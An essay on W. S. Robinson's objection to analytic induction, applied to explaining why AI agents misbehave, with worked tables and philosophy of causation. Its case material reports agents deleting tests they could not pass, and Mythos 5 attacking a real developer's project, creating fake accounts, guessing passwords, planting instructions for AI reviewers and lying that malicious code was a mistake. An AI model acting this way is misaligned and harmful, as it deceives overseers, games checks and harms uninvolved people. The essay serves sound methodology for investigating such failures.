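# Robinson's objection to case-based induction, and what it means for explaining why an AI model misbehaves

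## What does it mean to call something necessary or sufficient for a model's failure?

To explain why an AI model misbehaved, people usually name something that caused it, such as a part of the model's internal computation, a line in its instructions, or a dataset from its training. This can mean that the misbehaviour does not occur without the named cause, which makes the cause necessary, or that the misbehaviour always occurs with it, which makes it sufficient. Evidence that a cause is necessary is often no evidence that it is sufficient. In 1951 the sociologist W. S. Robinson used this difference to object to research that looks only at cases where the outcome happened.

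In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that an agent in one of its tests had submitted a malicious code change to a public open-source project. An agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. What caused the incident? The institute's figures, quoted by Constellation Research in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, cover 122 runs of the same cybersecurity challenge across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

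The challenge was not sufficient for the bad action, since 112 runs had the same challenge and no such action. Another model took two of the bad actions, so Mythos 5 was not necessary either. The count of bad actions doesn't show whether Mythos 5 was especially prone to them, because that also depends on how many of the 122 runs were its own. Often there are more possible causes to consider. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers a separate episode in which the company's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It discusses difficult tasks with no safe exit, agents' tampering with infrastructure, and the coverage of safeguards, among other things.

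### Components, activations, fine-tuning and ablation

A language model is a large neural network made up of billions of numbers called weights, which stay the same from one run to the next. A computer uses the weights to turn the text so far into a prediction of the next word or piece of a word. This calculation passes through many layers and produces intermediate numbers called activations, which change with every input.

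A component is any part of this computation that a researcher can single out. It may be a neuron, a circuit of several connected parts, or an attention head, which carries information from earlier words to later ones. It may also be a direction, which is a pattern across many activations.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples or with rewards for a certain kind of output. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can affect every later run. A training factor is a dataset, reward or instruction from training that someone proposes as the cause of a behaviour.

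In an ablation, a researcher removes or neutralises a suspected cause of a failure to see whether the failure goes away. The researcher may set a component's activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, delete a line from the prompt (the text that the model receives), or retrain the model without part of the data. Retraining can take far more resources than the other methods.

### One thousand runs

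The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1967), in *Mill's Methods of Induction*, states the two relations as generalisations. X is necessary for Y when all Y are X, and X is sufficient for Y when all X are Y. A failing case is a run in which the misbehaviour occurs, and any other run is a non-failing case. One failing case without the factor shows that the factor is not necessary, and one non-failing case with the factor shows that it is not sufficient. Water, to adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, is necessary for human life but not sufficient, since many places with water have no people.

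In an invented example, a company runs a coding agent 1,000 times, and a run counts as a failure if the agent deletes a test that its code could not pass. The prompt mentions a deadline in 400 of the runs and not in the other 600.

| | Failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in the prompt | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| No deadline | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

This is a fourfold table, which sorts cases by whether a factor is present and whether the outcome occurred. The lower-left cell, for failures without a deadline, is empty, so these cases don't refute the claim that a deadline is necessary for failure. The upper-right cell contains 360 runs that had a deadline and went well, and one would have been enough to refute the claim that a deadline is sufficient.

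All 40 failures occurred in runs with a deadline, but only 40 of the 400 runs with a deadline (10%) failed. These two fractions are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, but the first is out of all failures and the second is out of all runs with a deadline.

Suppose an investigator receives only the transcripts of the 40 failures (the left-hand column of the table) and finds a deadline in every one. If only 40 prompts had mentioned a deadline, the agent would have failed on all of them. If 40,000 had, it would have failed on one in a thousand. The 40 transcripts could be identical in both cases, so the investigator cannot learn from them that the agent failed on 10% of the prompts with a deadline. The investigator also cannot tell whether the deadline has anything to do with the failures. If all 1,000 prompts had mentioned a deadline, all 40 failures would have too, and the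 deadline might matter no more than the fact that the prompts were in English.

Even the claim that a deadline is necessary for the failure is less certain than the zero in the table makes it seem. If the agent failed in an average of one in every 200 runs without a deadline, a batch of 600 such runs would still contain no failures about 5% of the time. The zero is good evidence that these failures are rare, but one might still occur in the next thousand runs.

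### Mill's methods of agreement and difference

The investigator with 40 transcripts is using the method of agreement, which John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843). The investigator compares cases in which the outcome occurred and rules out every circumstance that is missing from at least one of them. Whatever is present in all of them is the candidate cause. Mackie illustrates this with a disease whose sufferers differ in race, living conditions and most of their diet, but have all gone a long time without fresh fruit or vegetables.

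The method of difference needs two cases, one with the outcome and one without, that are alike in every respect except one. Suppose a smith heats and hammers two pieces of iron in the same way, then dips only one in water while it is hot, and that piece comes out harder. The dipping is then the cause, or at least an indispensable part of it, since the heating and hammering may also be needed.

Mill thought much more highly of the method of difference than of the method of agreement. One thing may regularly precede another without causing it, as day precedes night, so agreement among cases doesn't settle what causes what. He thought agreement was mainly useful for suggesting which experiment to try. Nature very seldom supplies a pair of cases matched as closely as the method of difference requires, so someone usually has to make them.

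People who study AI models have a large advantage over sociologists here, because they can run the same weights on a prompt twice and remove one line the second time. But models usually generate each word partly at random, so two runs on an identical prompt may end differently. A fair comparison has to control this randomness or use many runs of each version. Mill also warns that the means of making a change, rather than the change itself, may produce the effect, and this applies to ablations too.

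Mackie rebuilt both methods as arguments by elimination. A failing case shows that any candidate absent from it is not necessary, and a non-failing case shows that any candidate present in it is not sufficient. Someone who has only failures can apply only the first rule. They can conclude that the deadline is sufficient only by assuming from the start that a single factor on the list is both necessary and sufficient, so the claim of sufficiency comes from the assumption rather than the transcripts. In the example the assumption is false, and the 360 non-failing runs with a deadline would have shown this.

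Looking only at failures can also leave more than one possible cause. Imagine that 20 of the 40 failing runs had a broken tool and the other 20 had a missing file. Every failure then had "a broken tool or a missing file", just as every failure had the deadline, and the method of agreement gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. Mackie calculates that ruling out such alternatives using only failures takes 2ⁿ failing cases, where *n* is the number of other possible causes. All the cases must have the deadline, and together they must cover every combination of the other factors being present or absent. For ten other factors, that is 1,024 cases.

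If an investigator had all 1,024 failing cases, and the listed factors together determined whether a run fails, it would follow that the deadline is sufficient, even without any non-failing cases. So the rule that failures cannot establish sufficiency has an exception in theory. The exception is of little use for a language model, because random draws also affect whether a run fails. An agent that failed one time in ten under every combination of factors would eventually produce all 1,024 failing cases. The deadline would then look sufficient, even though nine in ten runs with a deadline did not fail.

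### Always, or in the circumstances

Most causal claims about particular events do not contain the word "always", even silently. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. Nor was it sufficient, since the fire also needed something inflammable nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. The experts know all this, and they are not talking nonsense. Roughly, on Mackie's account, they often mean that the short circuit was necessary and sufficient in the circumstances, with the rest of the house as it was. (His fuller account treats the short circuit as one part of a larger sufficient condition.)

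The University of Notre Dame's *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* give Mackie's later definition of "necessary". X was necessary in the circumstances for Y if the two are distinct events, both occurred, and Y would not have occurred had X not occurred. "Sufficient in the circumstances" has two senses. In the weak sense, X was sufficient for Y whenever both occurred. In the strong sense, X would not have occurred if Y had not been going to occur, and Mackie doubted that our ordinary idea of a cause includes such a demanding condition. A more practical test of sufficiency for a model's failure is to take a case where the model does not fail, add the factor, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model now fails.

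A deadline can be necessary or sufficient for the coding agent's failure in some circumstances without being so in all of them. Suppose a second batch includes prompts that contain no deadline but threaten to shut the agent down, and one of those runs fails. That failure refutes the claim that a deadline is always necessary, but it has no bearing on whether the deadline was necessary in the circumstances of any of the first 40 failures. To find that out, a researcher can delete the deadline from one of those 40 prompts and run it again with everything else fixed. If the agent now behaves, the deadline was necessary in that case. Likewise, if adding a deadline to one of the 600 other prompts turns a good run into a failure, the deadline is sufficient in those circumstances, even though 360 runs refute the claim that it always is. A well-matched pair of runs can support a claim about one set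 of circumstances, but a claim about all circumstances requires a great many cases and some assumption about the cases nobody has tried.

How much counts as "the circumstances" depends on the question. Mackie uses "causal field" for the range of cases within which one asks why the outcome occurs in some and not in others. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. The 1,000 runs of the coding agent all came from one model with one training history, so no training factor can distinguish the failures from the other runs within that field. A training factor may still be the cause in a wider field that includes models without that training.

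Some logical readings of "necessary" and "sufficient" also fail as explanations. If a deadline always led to a failure, then failure would be a necessary condition of a deadline, in the sense that no deadline ever came without one. But the deadline wouldn't depend on the failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces such puzzles to the difference between a reason why something happened and a reason for thinking that it happened. Its example is a woman with a knack for spotting which seminars will be good. Her presence is evidence that a seminar is good, but it does nothing to make the seminar good. Similarly, a component that is active in every failing case could be a reliable sign of the failure without contributing to it.

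For inference, though, necessity and sufficiency are interchangeable. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright pointed out that B is necessary for A exactly when the absence of B is sufficient for the absence of A. So "C is necessary for F" means "without C, no F". A researcher who establishes that removing a component always stops a failure has shown that the component's absence is sufficient for the failure's absence. This leaves open how often the failure occurs when the component is present.

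## What did Robinson argue, and how good are the replies?

Robinson objected to analytic induction, a method that American sociologists took up in the 1930s to explain crime, addiction and other behaviour. The researcher studies cases of an outcome one after another, revising the explanation or the definition of the outcome until no exception remains. Sociologists hoped to find causes that hold in every case, rather than the tendencies that statistics offered.

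### From Znaniecki to Becker

The Polish sociologist Florian Znaniecki set out the method in *The Method of Sociology* (1934), but his reasons for wanting it are clearest in a slightly earlier paper, *The Analysis of Social Process*. There he imagines a sociologist who finds that 600 of 1,000 criminals come from bad homes, against 300 of 1,000 non-criminals, and who concludes that a bad home is a factor in crime. Znaniecki complained that nobody then tries to explain the exceptions, which here are the 400 criminals who did not come from bad homes and the 300 non-criminals who did. He wanted laws like those of physics, with the form "Under conditions A, if B, then C, unless X". When a researcher finds an apparent exception to such a law, they look for X and may discover a new law.

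Under this formula, B is always sufficient for C, given conditions A and the absence of X. Znaniecki also asked for an explanation of both kinds of exception, cases where the outcome occurs without the factor and cases where the factor occurs without the outcome. The method his successors practised deals with only the first kind.

Donald Cressey, who used case-based induction to study embezzlers, broke the procedure into steps, which Sosa (2019) summarises in *La inducción analítica como método sociológico desde una perspectiva histórica*. The researcher roughly defines the outcome, proposes an explanation, and checks whether it fits one case. If it doesn't, the researcher either changes the explanation to cover the case or redefines the outcome to exclude it. The researcher then examines more cases, one at a time, until new ones stop forcing changes. Every case that forces a change has the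 outcome but lacks the proposed cause. People who had the cause but escaped the outcome are not cases of the outcome, so the steps give the researcher no reason to examine them.

The best-known example is Alfred Lindesmith's study of opiate addiction, first published in 1947 and based on interviews with more than 60 addicts. Lindesmith wanted to explain why some people who take opiates long enough to become physically dependent become addicts, while others in what look like the same conditions do not. He concluded that addiction begins when people realise that their distress comes from withdrawal and take the drug to relieve it, and that someone who blames the same symptoms on another illness does not become an addict. He reached this explanation by revising earlier ones whenever an interview contradicted them. According to Hammersley (2010), Lindesmith took from the philosopher George Herbert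 Mead the idea that science advances by studying exceptions.

Cressey interviewed convicted embezzlers about their lives before, during and after the crime. The sociologist Charles Ragin puts their number at 210 in *Analytic Induction for Social Research* (2023). Cressey concluded that three conditions were necessary for embezzlement: the embezzlers had a financial problem that they felt unable to share, they believed that taking the money was the only way to solve it, and they had found a way to justify this to themselves. Some told themselves that they were borrowing, others that the money was really theirs.

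In 1953, Howard Becker used interviews with 50 marijuana users to work out how people come to smoke marijuana for pleasure. He concluded that they have to learn to smoke it properly, to notice the effects and to enjoy them. Some users had not gone through these steps. Becker found that they smoked only to look cool, so he restricted his explanation to people who smoked for pleasure.

### Robinson's objection

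In *The Logical Structure of Analytic Induction* (1951), Robinson assessed the method as a guide to research, as a way to identify causes, and as a proof that its generalisations hold in every case. He had few objections to it as a guide to research. According to Sosa, Robinson thought the method's explanations seemed complete because researchers kept revising their hypotheses. He thought other sociologists could be just as persistent, and that the main difference was how far people took a study before publishing it.

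Robinson's main objection was to the causal analysis. Suppose that every embezzler Cressey met had all three conditions. To test whether the conditions are sufficient, a researcher would have to look for other people in positions of trust who had all three and check whether any of them did not embezzle. Those who did not would not be in prison for embezzlement, so interviews with convicts can fit Cressey's explanation perfectly without testing whether the conditions are sufficient.

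Cressey's one source of comparison was his convicts' own pasts. Ragin notes that Cressey argued they had not embezzled before the conditions arose. This is some evidence, but a period with neither the conditions nor the crime doesn't test whether the conditions are sufficient. It would be more useful to look for periods when all three conditions were already in place and the future embezzler took nothing. In a 1947 textbook, Cressey and Edwin Sutherland wrote that a scientific explanation describes conditions that are always present when a phenomenon occurs and never present when it does not. That standard calls for such evidence, because interviews with embezzlers bear only on whether the conditions are always present when embezzlement occurs.

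Robinson concluded that analytic induction cannot predict. Knowing that every embezzler had a secret debt doesn't tell a bank how likely a cashier with a secret debt is to steal. He thought that to predict this, researchers had to add a statistical comparison of cases with and without the outcome.

Robinson pointed out that a run of cases without exceptions doesn't rule out later ones, though he granted that no scientific method could. But a statistical approach would at least put an upper limit on how common exceptions might be. If Cressey had fixed his hypothesis in advance, drawn 210 embezzlers at random and found no exceptions, he could have said with 95% confidence that exceptions make up less than about 1.4% of embezzlers. For 60 addicts, the limit would be about 5%.

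Even these limits don't hold for analytic induction, because researchers change the hypothesis to fit the cases as they go. A case that helped to shape the final hypothesis can't also test it. If Cressey had made his last revision after the 180th interview, only the remaining 30 would have tested the final hypothesis, and the limit would rise to about 9.5%. Convicts also aren't a random sample of embezzlers, since the cleverest may never reach court.

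Analytic induction can't prove that a condition is necessary, though people often sum up Robinson's argument by saying that the method can find necessary conditions but not sufficient ones. When all the cases studied share a condition, the claim that it is necessary has only survived the attempts to refute it so far. *Looking Back at Other People's Money* (Klenowski and Copes, 2013) found strong support for Cressey's view that embezzlers justify the crime to themselves, but the problem they can't share, which he had also claimed was necessary, seemed to matter less than it once had.

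Lindesmith disliked Robinson's statistical remedy. He argued that a theory which accepts some exceptions in advance can never be shown to be false, because whoever holds it can dismiss each contrary case as an exception. He was right that no single case can refute such a theory, but a theory that allows 5% exceptions is wrong if a fair sample contains 30%. His better argument was that the strength of the evidence depends on how varied the cases are and how well the researcher knows each one, as well as on how many there are. Sixty addicts who differ in age, class, drug and history eliminate far more rival explanations than sixty patients from one ward.

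### Lindesmith and Turner reply

In 1952 Lindesmith replied that his conditions were sufficient as well as necessary. He had some grounds for this, since he had not considered only addicts. His research started from the existence of people who were dependent on opiates but not addicted. Under his theory, they were not addicted because they had not connected their distress with the drug. Robinson himself praised the study for implicitly combining analytic induction with a more statistical outlook.

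But the non-addicts Lindesmith had in mind neither recognised their withdrawal nor became addicted. They show that physical dependence is not sufficient for addiction, and they make it plausible that recognition is the missing part. A counterexample to his full theory would be someone who recognised the withdrawal, took the drug, felt the relief and still did not become an addict. Support for the sufficiency claim depends on how well researchers have searched for such people, and interviewing more addicts does not help with that search. The reply therefore supports Robinson's main point, because the sufficiency claim now depends on evidence about people who are not addicts.

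The sociologist Ralph Turner offered a different diagnosis in 1953. According to Sosa, he thought that researchers who use analytic induction adjust the causes and the definition of the outcome to each other until the causes follow from the definition. The resulting universal generalisation amounts to a definition and its logical consequences, and gives no empirical prediction. Turner did see some value in this, because a definition reached this way may pick out cases that really share a cause.

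Becker's study is the easiest to criticize. One of his conditions is that people learn to enjoy the effects of marijuana, and the outcome is that they use it for pleasure. Nobody could use it for pleasure without enjoying it, so interviews aren't needed to show that this condition is necessary. Even here, it is less certain that his conditions are sufficient, since someone might learn to enjoy marijuana and then give it up for fear of arrest.

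Ragin suggests that Lindesmith's confidence in sufficiency came partly from this closeness between the conditions and the outcome. If so, it was a poor reason, because conditions that only redescribe the outcome are sufficient for it by definition, as being an unmarried man is sufficient for being a bachelor. To predict an outcome, a researcher has to be able to tell, before it occurs, that the conditions are present. Lindesmith's theory meets this requirement better than Becker's, because a doctor can ask patients whether they know why they feel ill without knowing whether they will become addicts.

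Explanations of a model's failure can go wrong in the same way. The explanation that a coding agent deleted a test "because it had decided to get rid of the test" will fit almost every failing transcript and is hardly more informative than the word "deleted".

### Explaining how, and explaining whether

Ragin agrees with Robinson that classic analytic induction is mainly about necessary conditions, and he concedes that it may seem to overlook cases where the cause is present but the outcome is absent. But he argues that Robinson misjudged the method's purpose, which is to learn how an outcome comes about rather than why it occurs in some cases and not in others. That requires cases in which the outcome occurred. In Theda Skocpol's study of social revolutions, for instance, the state had broken down before each revolution. States have also broken down in many places without a revolution, so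 breakdown is a poor predictor, but it could still be an essential part of how revolutions happen.

Cases where the outcome occurred can also settle some disputes on their own. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had successfully managed shared resources themselves. Many people believed that users would ruin such resources without state oversight. Her cases refuted the strict version of this belief, that state oversight is necessary. But they could not show that the features these communities shared, such as clear rules and the punishment of violators, are sufficient for success, because communities that failed may have had them too.

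So Ragin is right that cases of the outcome are the proper evidence for at least one question. But he concedes a lot by describing his own, more flexible version of the method as primarily descriptive, and by relying on theory and background knowledge to decide which shared conditions are causally relevant. He needs that knowledge because revolutions also share irrelevant conditions, such as having weather. He calls a combination of shared conditions a "recipe", which implies that together they are enough to produce the outcome. If many countries had all the conditions and no revolution, something is missing from the list, and studying only revolutions will not reveal it.

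Ragin also argues that the cases Robinson wanted to add are hard to choose. He illustrates this with protests against austerity measures that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) demands when it helps countries restructure their debts. Which countries might have had such a protest but didn't? They could be all developing countries, or only those with heavy debts, or only those on which the IMF imposed severe terms. He has invented figures for 60 indebted countries, which fit into a fourfold table:

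| | No severe austerity | Severe austerity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Little or no protest | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Protests occurred in 25 of the 40 countries with severe austerity (62.5%) and in 5 of the 20 without it (25%). If a researcher adds 100 countries that had no debts, no austerity and no protests, the correlation between austerity and protest rises from 0.35 to 0.65, although nothing has changed in the original 60. This is a real danger for the comparison Robinson recommended.

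The 100 extra countries don't affect a test of sufficiency. They all go into the lower-left cell, and the test uses only the column for severe austerity, where 25 of 40 countries still had protests. A researcher testing for sufficiency only has to find the countries that had severe austerity, and doesn't have to decide which countries might have protested. Ragin's argument therefore counts against Robinson's remedy but not against his objection.

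Ragin also objects that cases without the outcome are usually a mixture. He imagines a study of electoral fraud in which every case of fraud has an unpopular regime, politics based on patronage, a leader who dominates the military and a viable opposition. Other countries have all four conditions but no fraud. In some, international observers prevented it. In others, the government cancelled the election or an uprising removed the regime. Ragin would have the researcher ask what happened instead in each country and treat each answer as an outcome with its own causes.

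This is good advice, and it leads back to Znaniecki's formula, under which the four conditions produce fraud unless observers supervise the vote. But a country with all four conditions and a clean election is still a counterexample to the claim that those conditions are sufficient for fraud, even if it is also an example of something else. Ragin more or less accepts this, writing that if such cases exist, "they do matter".

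### How redefinition removes exceptions

The five countries that had protests without severe austerity are exceptions to the claim that severe austerity is necessary for protests. Ragin describes several ways a researcher could deal with them. They could widen the condition, either to "severe austerity or heavy debt" or to moderate austerity. They could narrow the outcome to acute protests, or to broad-based protests if trade unions led the protests in those five countries. Or they could limit the claim to low-income countries. The percentages below follow from Ragin's figures.

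| Revision | Protest without the condition | Protest with the condition | Condition without protest | Share of countries with the condition that had a protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 15 | 62.5% |
| Severe austerity or heavy debt | 0 | 30 | 18 | 62.5% |
| Moderate or severe austerity | 0 | 30 | 19 | 61.2% |
| Broad-based protests only | 0 | 22 | 18 | 55.0% |
| Acute protests only | 0 | 19 | 21 | 47.5% |
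| Low-income countries only | 0 | 20 | 13 | 60.6% |

Every revision removes all five exceptions, so the condition looks necessary, but no revision brings it closer to being sufficient. The number of countries with the condition and no protest rises in four of the five revisions, and falls in the last only because the researcher dropped 15 countries from the study.

The figures are invented, but part of this pattern would appear with any figures. Widening the condition adds countries that meet it, and each added country that had no protest is a new counterexample to sufficiency. Narrowing the outcome means that some countries no longer count as having had a protest, and any of these that meet the condition become counterexamples too. Neither change can remove a counterexample to sufficiency. These changes are the two standard repairs in analytic induction, so the problem is a little worse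 than Robinson's argument suggests. The method leaves sufficiency untested and also pushes researchers towards explanations that are less likely to be sufficient.

In his remaining argument, Ragin does the opposite and adds conditions. His example is severe austerity combined with government corruption, high inflation and earlier political mobilisation. Fewer countries meet all four conditions than have severe austerity, so with enough conditions all 15 counterexamples may drop out, and the combination would then look sufficient. Ragin thinks this also helps explain Lindesmith's claim. But a researcher has to examine countries without protests to learn that no counterexamples remain, which is what Robinson asked for. Adding conditions can also create new exceptions to necessity, since some countries may have had a protest without the extra conditions.

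Counterexamples can disappear by luck, too. Suppose a study of three revolutions finds 15 other countries that had the proposed cause but no revolution. The researcher considers 40 further conditions, all irrelevant, each present in half of all countries and independent of the rest. By chance, about five of them will have been present in all three revolutions. If the researcher adds those five to the recipe, on average fewer than one of the 15 counterexamples will meet it. If none does, the recipe will look both necessary and sufficient, even though all five additions are coincidences. With 30 revolutions instead of three, the chance that any one such condition is present in all of them is about one in a billion, so the absence of counterexamples would be much stronger evidence for the recipe.

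### Discovery or evasion?

Redefining an outcome can be legitimate. Doctors learned something when they stopped treating "fever" as one disease and separated malaria from influenza. Ragin asks researchers to make their revisions openly and base them on a close comparison of the exceptions with the other cases. His example of broad-based protest has another strength, though he doesn't dwell on it: the new definition applies to all 60 countries, and three that had fitted the hypothesis no longer do, since the 25 protests under severe austerity become 22. A revision that removed only the exceptions would be more suspicious.

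It matters even more whether someone can apply the new definition without knowing if the proposed cause was present. A researcher could judge from newspaper reports whether a protest was broad-based without looking at the government's budget. It is less clear that Lindesmith's definition can be applied this way. In the final version of his study, as Sosa describes it, he separated true addiction from "habituation", in which there is no withdrawal syndrome. But withdrawal is part of his explanation of addiction, so if its absence is all that makes a case one of habituation, no addict without withdrawal could ever count against him. He would need another way to tell the two groups apart. They might differ in the craving he set out to explain, if interviewers established it separately from withdrawal.

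Ragin proposes a way to make this kind of evasion harder. The researcher treats the exceptions as a subtype of the outcome with its own causes, rather than discarding them, and then has to find differences in the outcome that match the difference in causes. For example, union-led protests might consist of strikes and peaceful demonstrations, while broad-based ones also include riots. New cases also help. The new definition came from the five awkward countries, so they can't confirm it, but a sixth country might.

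Suppose an engineer believes that a coding agent deletes tests only when it has a deadline, and then finds a deletion in a run without one. The engineer has the same choice. If the deleted test was an exact duplicate of another, the agent may have been tidying up. The engineer can reasonably call that a different behaviour, and should then check the earlier failures for duplicates too. If the run differs from the earlier failures only in having no deadline, the engineer should give up the claim.

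### Selecting on the dependent variable

Political scientists make a related criticism of studies that "select on the dependent variable", meaning that they choose cases by their outcome. Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba warned strongly against this in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994). Ragin retells their example, an imaginary plot of business graduates' incomes against the number of accounting courses they took. Income rises steeply with the number of courses across all the graduates, but much less steeply among those who earn more than $100,000. Graduates who took few accounting courses earn that much only if something else has raised their income, so a study of this group alone would miss much of the difference that the courses make.

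Ragin answers that 82% of the high earners had taken three or four accounting courses, and that a researcher looking for what they had in common would have noticed this. This is not a good answer, because the figure is impressive only to someone who has already seen the data on the other graduates. If 82% of all the graduates had taken three or four courses, it would be no evidence that accounting has anything to do with income.

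His account of what each test requires gives a much better answer. To test whether a condition is necessary, a researcher checks what share of the cases of the outcome had it, which is 25 of 30 in the original table of indebted countries. Cases without the outcome are left out because they can't refute the claim. Someone who wants to know whether state breakdown is necessary for revolution should therefore collect as many and as varied revolutions as possible. Adding peaceful countries would not make the test any harder to pass. King, Keohane and Verba were concerned with how much difference a cause makes, which is a separate question that does require cases without the outcome. Those cases are also needed to tell whether a necessary condition is interesting or just present nearly everywhere.

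By the same reasoning, to test sufficiency, a researcher should choose cases by the proposed cause. For Cressey's theory, that would mean finding bank employees who have a secret debt and a ready excuse and see no other way out, then counting how many don't steal.

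## What can failing transcripts, or the replay of an incident, show?

Most investigations of AI models start from failures rather than from cases chosen by their proposed cause. Somebody notices a bad run and searches for others like it. In summer 2026, for example, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a snapshot of the serious misbehaviour they found when they searched for it in agents from six developers. A search like that shows what models are capable of, but it can't show what triggers the behaviour unless the researchers also keep the runs in which the behaviour didn't occur.

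### What a collection of failures has in common

In all ten transcripts from July 2026 in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, the agent had internet access. An analyst with only those transcripts could conclude that access was necessary, and it certainly was, since an agent can't attack anyone online without it. But AISI had deliberately enabled it for the evaluation, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so the 112 uneventful runs had it too. A condition that every run meets is trivially necessary and can't explain why only ten went wrong, though it may still be the best thing to change. AISI has since restricted internet access in these tests, which blocks this kind of failure whatever its other causes are.

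Some shared features come from the way people gathered the cases. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents in which Claude models had acted on the open internet during cybersecurity tests. To look for more, its researchers scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Every incident found this way will show signs of internet access, because the scan filtered out transcripts without them.

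In all four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One failing case from elsewhere was enough to show that this false description wasn't necessary for such failures. In AISI's worst run, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) contained no such description, and Mythos 5 attacked a real person anyway. An analyst with only the four incidents might well have concluded that the description was necessary, but those tests were likely to share a good deal because they all came from the same outside partner.

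To judge whether Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behaviour, the analyst would also need the number of runs for each model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives these totals, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Unsanctioned action | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 | 34 | 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 34 | 35 |
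| Five other models | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Total | 10 | 112 | 122 |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs and the other models in about 1% of theirs. This is good evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to it, although the evaluation used two simulated networks, and the models may not have faced them in equal proportions. The 34 Mythos 5 runs without unsanctioned action show that using this model was not sufficient for the failure.

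Failures in one collection may also have different causes. Anthropic examined eight other Mythos 5 runs. In six, the model repeatedly guessed the password of the evaluation computer, and in five it tried to plant instructions for any AI system that might review its code. Elsewhere it published a fake payment page to spread malware. If these acts had separate causes, the method of agreement will eliminate every one of those causes, since each is missing from some of the failures. It will leave only something vague, such as "the model was trying to finish its task", which is also true of the good runs.

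A cause may explain only one kind of failure. The instructions in some of AISI's challenges put a network that the agent needed off limits. Mythos 5 had such instructions in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in seven. That contradiction could explain much of this failure, but it would not contribute to failures in runs with sound instructions. It therefore makes sense to sort failures by what the model did before looking for what they share.

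The definition of the behavior can also shift to fit the explanation. For example, an analyst might collect cases of "deception" and propose that models deceive when they see no honest way to finish a task. The analyst then finds a transcript in which a model lied although an honest solution was available, and decides that the model was confused rather than deceptive. After a few such decisions, "deception" means lying when the model sees no honest alternative, so no transcript can contradict the explanation. Analytic induction has the same problem when researchers redefine the outcome to exclude contrary cases.

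This could easily happen with the Mythos 5 transcripts. The model created fake accounts to vouch for its code, which almost anyone would call deception. It also described a real developer as a "persona" in the exercise, but that could be a lie, a mistake or wishful thinking. An analyst can avoid much of the problem by defining deception in terms of specific acts, such as creating a false identity, and asking someone who doesn't know the hypothesis to look for those acts in both good and bad runs.

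### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

Researchers who look inside a model also often reason from positive cases. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations that seems to correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher can run a large amount of text through the model, pick the twenty passages that activate the feature most, and read them. If people are lying in all twenty, the researcher may call the feature "deception".

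Here the researcher selected the twenty passages by their outcome, which is strong activation of the feature. The feature's name suggests that it is active whenever a passage involves deception and inactive otherwise. The twenty passages can't show that deception is sufficient to activate the feature, because deceptive passages that left it inactive would not be among them. They are also weak evidence that deception is necessary, since the feature may respond less strongly to thousands of passages on other subjects.

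Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early language model, that top examples can mislead. They collected the sentences that most activated a given neuron from several bodies of text. The top sentences from one body of text often had an obvious theme, but those from another could have quite a different theme for the same neuron. A researcher who had used only one source would have confidently given the neuron a name that was wrong or at best partly right.

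Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic checked a feature more thoroughly in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The feature seemed to respond to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the units of text in the training data but 81% of those on which the feature was active. This figure covers weak activations as well as strong ones, so it is much better evidence than a list of top examples. But it still covers only text that activated the feature, so the researchers also measured how closely the feature's activity tracked Arabic across text in general, including text where the feature was inactive.

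Researchers who want to explain a failure by a "deception" feature need to do the same check on non-failing runs. The feature may be just as active when a model honestly summarises a detective novel or helps a user report a fraud. If so, its activity in a failing transcript shows little more than that the transcript had something to do with lying. Even if the feature is active only in failures, researchers still have to intervene on the model to tell whether it causes the failures or only accompanies them.

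### Replaying the AISI incident

A replay supplies some of the comparison that a transcript lacks. Nearly all the information available to a language model during a run is in the text so far, so researchers can change one thing in a saved transcript and have the model continue from there, repeating each version many times.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, October 2026) describes the institute's replays of the worst of the ten runs. Mythos 5 had been trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. When the permitted methods failed, it guessed that a machine on the network downloaded software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it chose a project belonging to a real developer with no connection to the test. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the intended victim is expected to install. When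 an outside developer pointed out the malicious code, Mythos 5 passed it off as an honest mistake and tried to put the code back.

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas". The obvious explanation is that it attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing what they told the model.

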